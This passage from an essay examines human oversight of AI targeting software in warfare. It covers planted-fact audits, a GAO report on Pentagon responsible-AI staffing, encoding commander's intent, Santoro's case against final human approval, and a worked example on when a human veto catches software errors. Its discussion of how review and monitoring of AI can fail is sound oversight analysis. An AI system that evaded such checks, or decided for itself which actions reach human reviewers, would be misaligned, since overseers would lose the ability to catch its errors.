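A panel of experts could judge the cases that nothing else can settle, but the experts may have taken the same targeting course as the officers. If both groups made the same mistake, the audit would count it as a success.

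These substitutes all apply to what is at the depot, not to whether bombing it would have widened the war. On that question, auditors can test only whether people noticed the relevant facts. They could plant the fact that neither side has struck beyond twenty kilometres, then count how often the officers, the software, both or neither mention it.

The Pentagon may lack the staff to run audits on this scale. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. The division that helps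 teach those guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had hired three. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but an audit that must start again after each update needs staff who stay with the system.

### Is the final approval the wrong place for a veto?

Some specialists think these efforts focus on the wrong moment. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that human control comes far too late if it begins when an AI system prompts someone to approve a strike. By then the software may have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the person a few narrow options. But requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that made AI attractive.

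They would instead build the commander's intent into the software before an operation begins. Their model treats the system's behaviour as a spectrum, from things that should change slowly, such as political limits and long-term aims, to quick reactions to events. A weighting function preserves the slow elements and strengthens or weakens the quick ones according to the risk. They offer no test and don't explain how to turn "avoid widening the war" into a weight.

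Some limits are easy to encode, though. If the commander had set the software to put anything beyond twenty kilometres in a separate category, the depot would not have appeared at the top of the ordinary list. The general would have known from the first screen that this was a different kind of decision.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, also objects to final approval, but because he thinks the person giving it is unreliable. In his example, soldiers see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat, and they have to judge from its movements and timing whether it carries explosives. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can put them into a model, and if they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition distorted by stress and fatigue.

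He gives the same answer to the objection that combat is too varied for a model. If a system trained on extensive data cannot handle a situation, one frightened person with seconds to decide probably cannot either. Leaders should therefore decide in advance how many missed threats they will accept to avoid killing civilians. During the fighting, operators should watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong and intervene then, instead of second-guessing individual targets. The people who designed and bought the system would share responsibility, according to how careful they had been.

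Santoro is right about stress, as the Vincennes incident shows. But he limits his claim to operators who have "no more information than the system itself possesses". His argument is much weaker when a second sensor or an adviser outside the system gives the reviewer information that the system lacks.

A reviewer can be worth having even if she is less accurate than the software. In the worked example, the operator is wrong twice as often as the software but still stops 44 of its 100 errors, if she doesn't defer to it. If stress doubled her error rate to 40 per cent and the correlation stayed at 0.3, she would stop only about 16, which is close to what Santoro fears. If her errors were independent of the software's, she would stop 60 at that same error rate. A separate source of data could therefore turn a nearly useless veto into a fairly good one under stress.

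Watching for patterns also works better for repeated decisions than for one-off ones. An operator who sees the system flag forty bakeries as targets in one morning can tell that something is wrong. A first strike on an enemy capital happens once and may start a larger war before any pattern appears. A design mistake is similarly dangerous because the software will repeat the mistake in every headquarters that uses it.

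Early limits and a final veto can work together if the army decides beforehand which orders are escalatory. Routine strikes could go ahead under limits that commanders set in advance, with people monitoring the results. A strike beyond twenty kilometres would go to the reviewer with separate data and the adviser who is off the system, and either could stop it. A clerk should be able to tell from a map whether an order needs this review. If the software decides which strikes count as escalatory, a single error could both misidentify the target and keep the order from the people most likely to notice the mistake.
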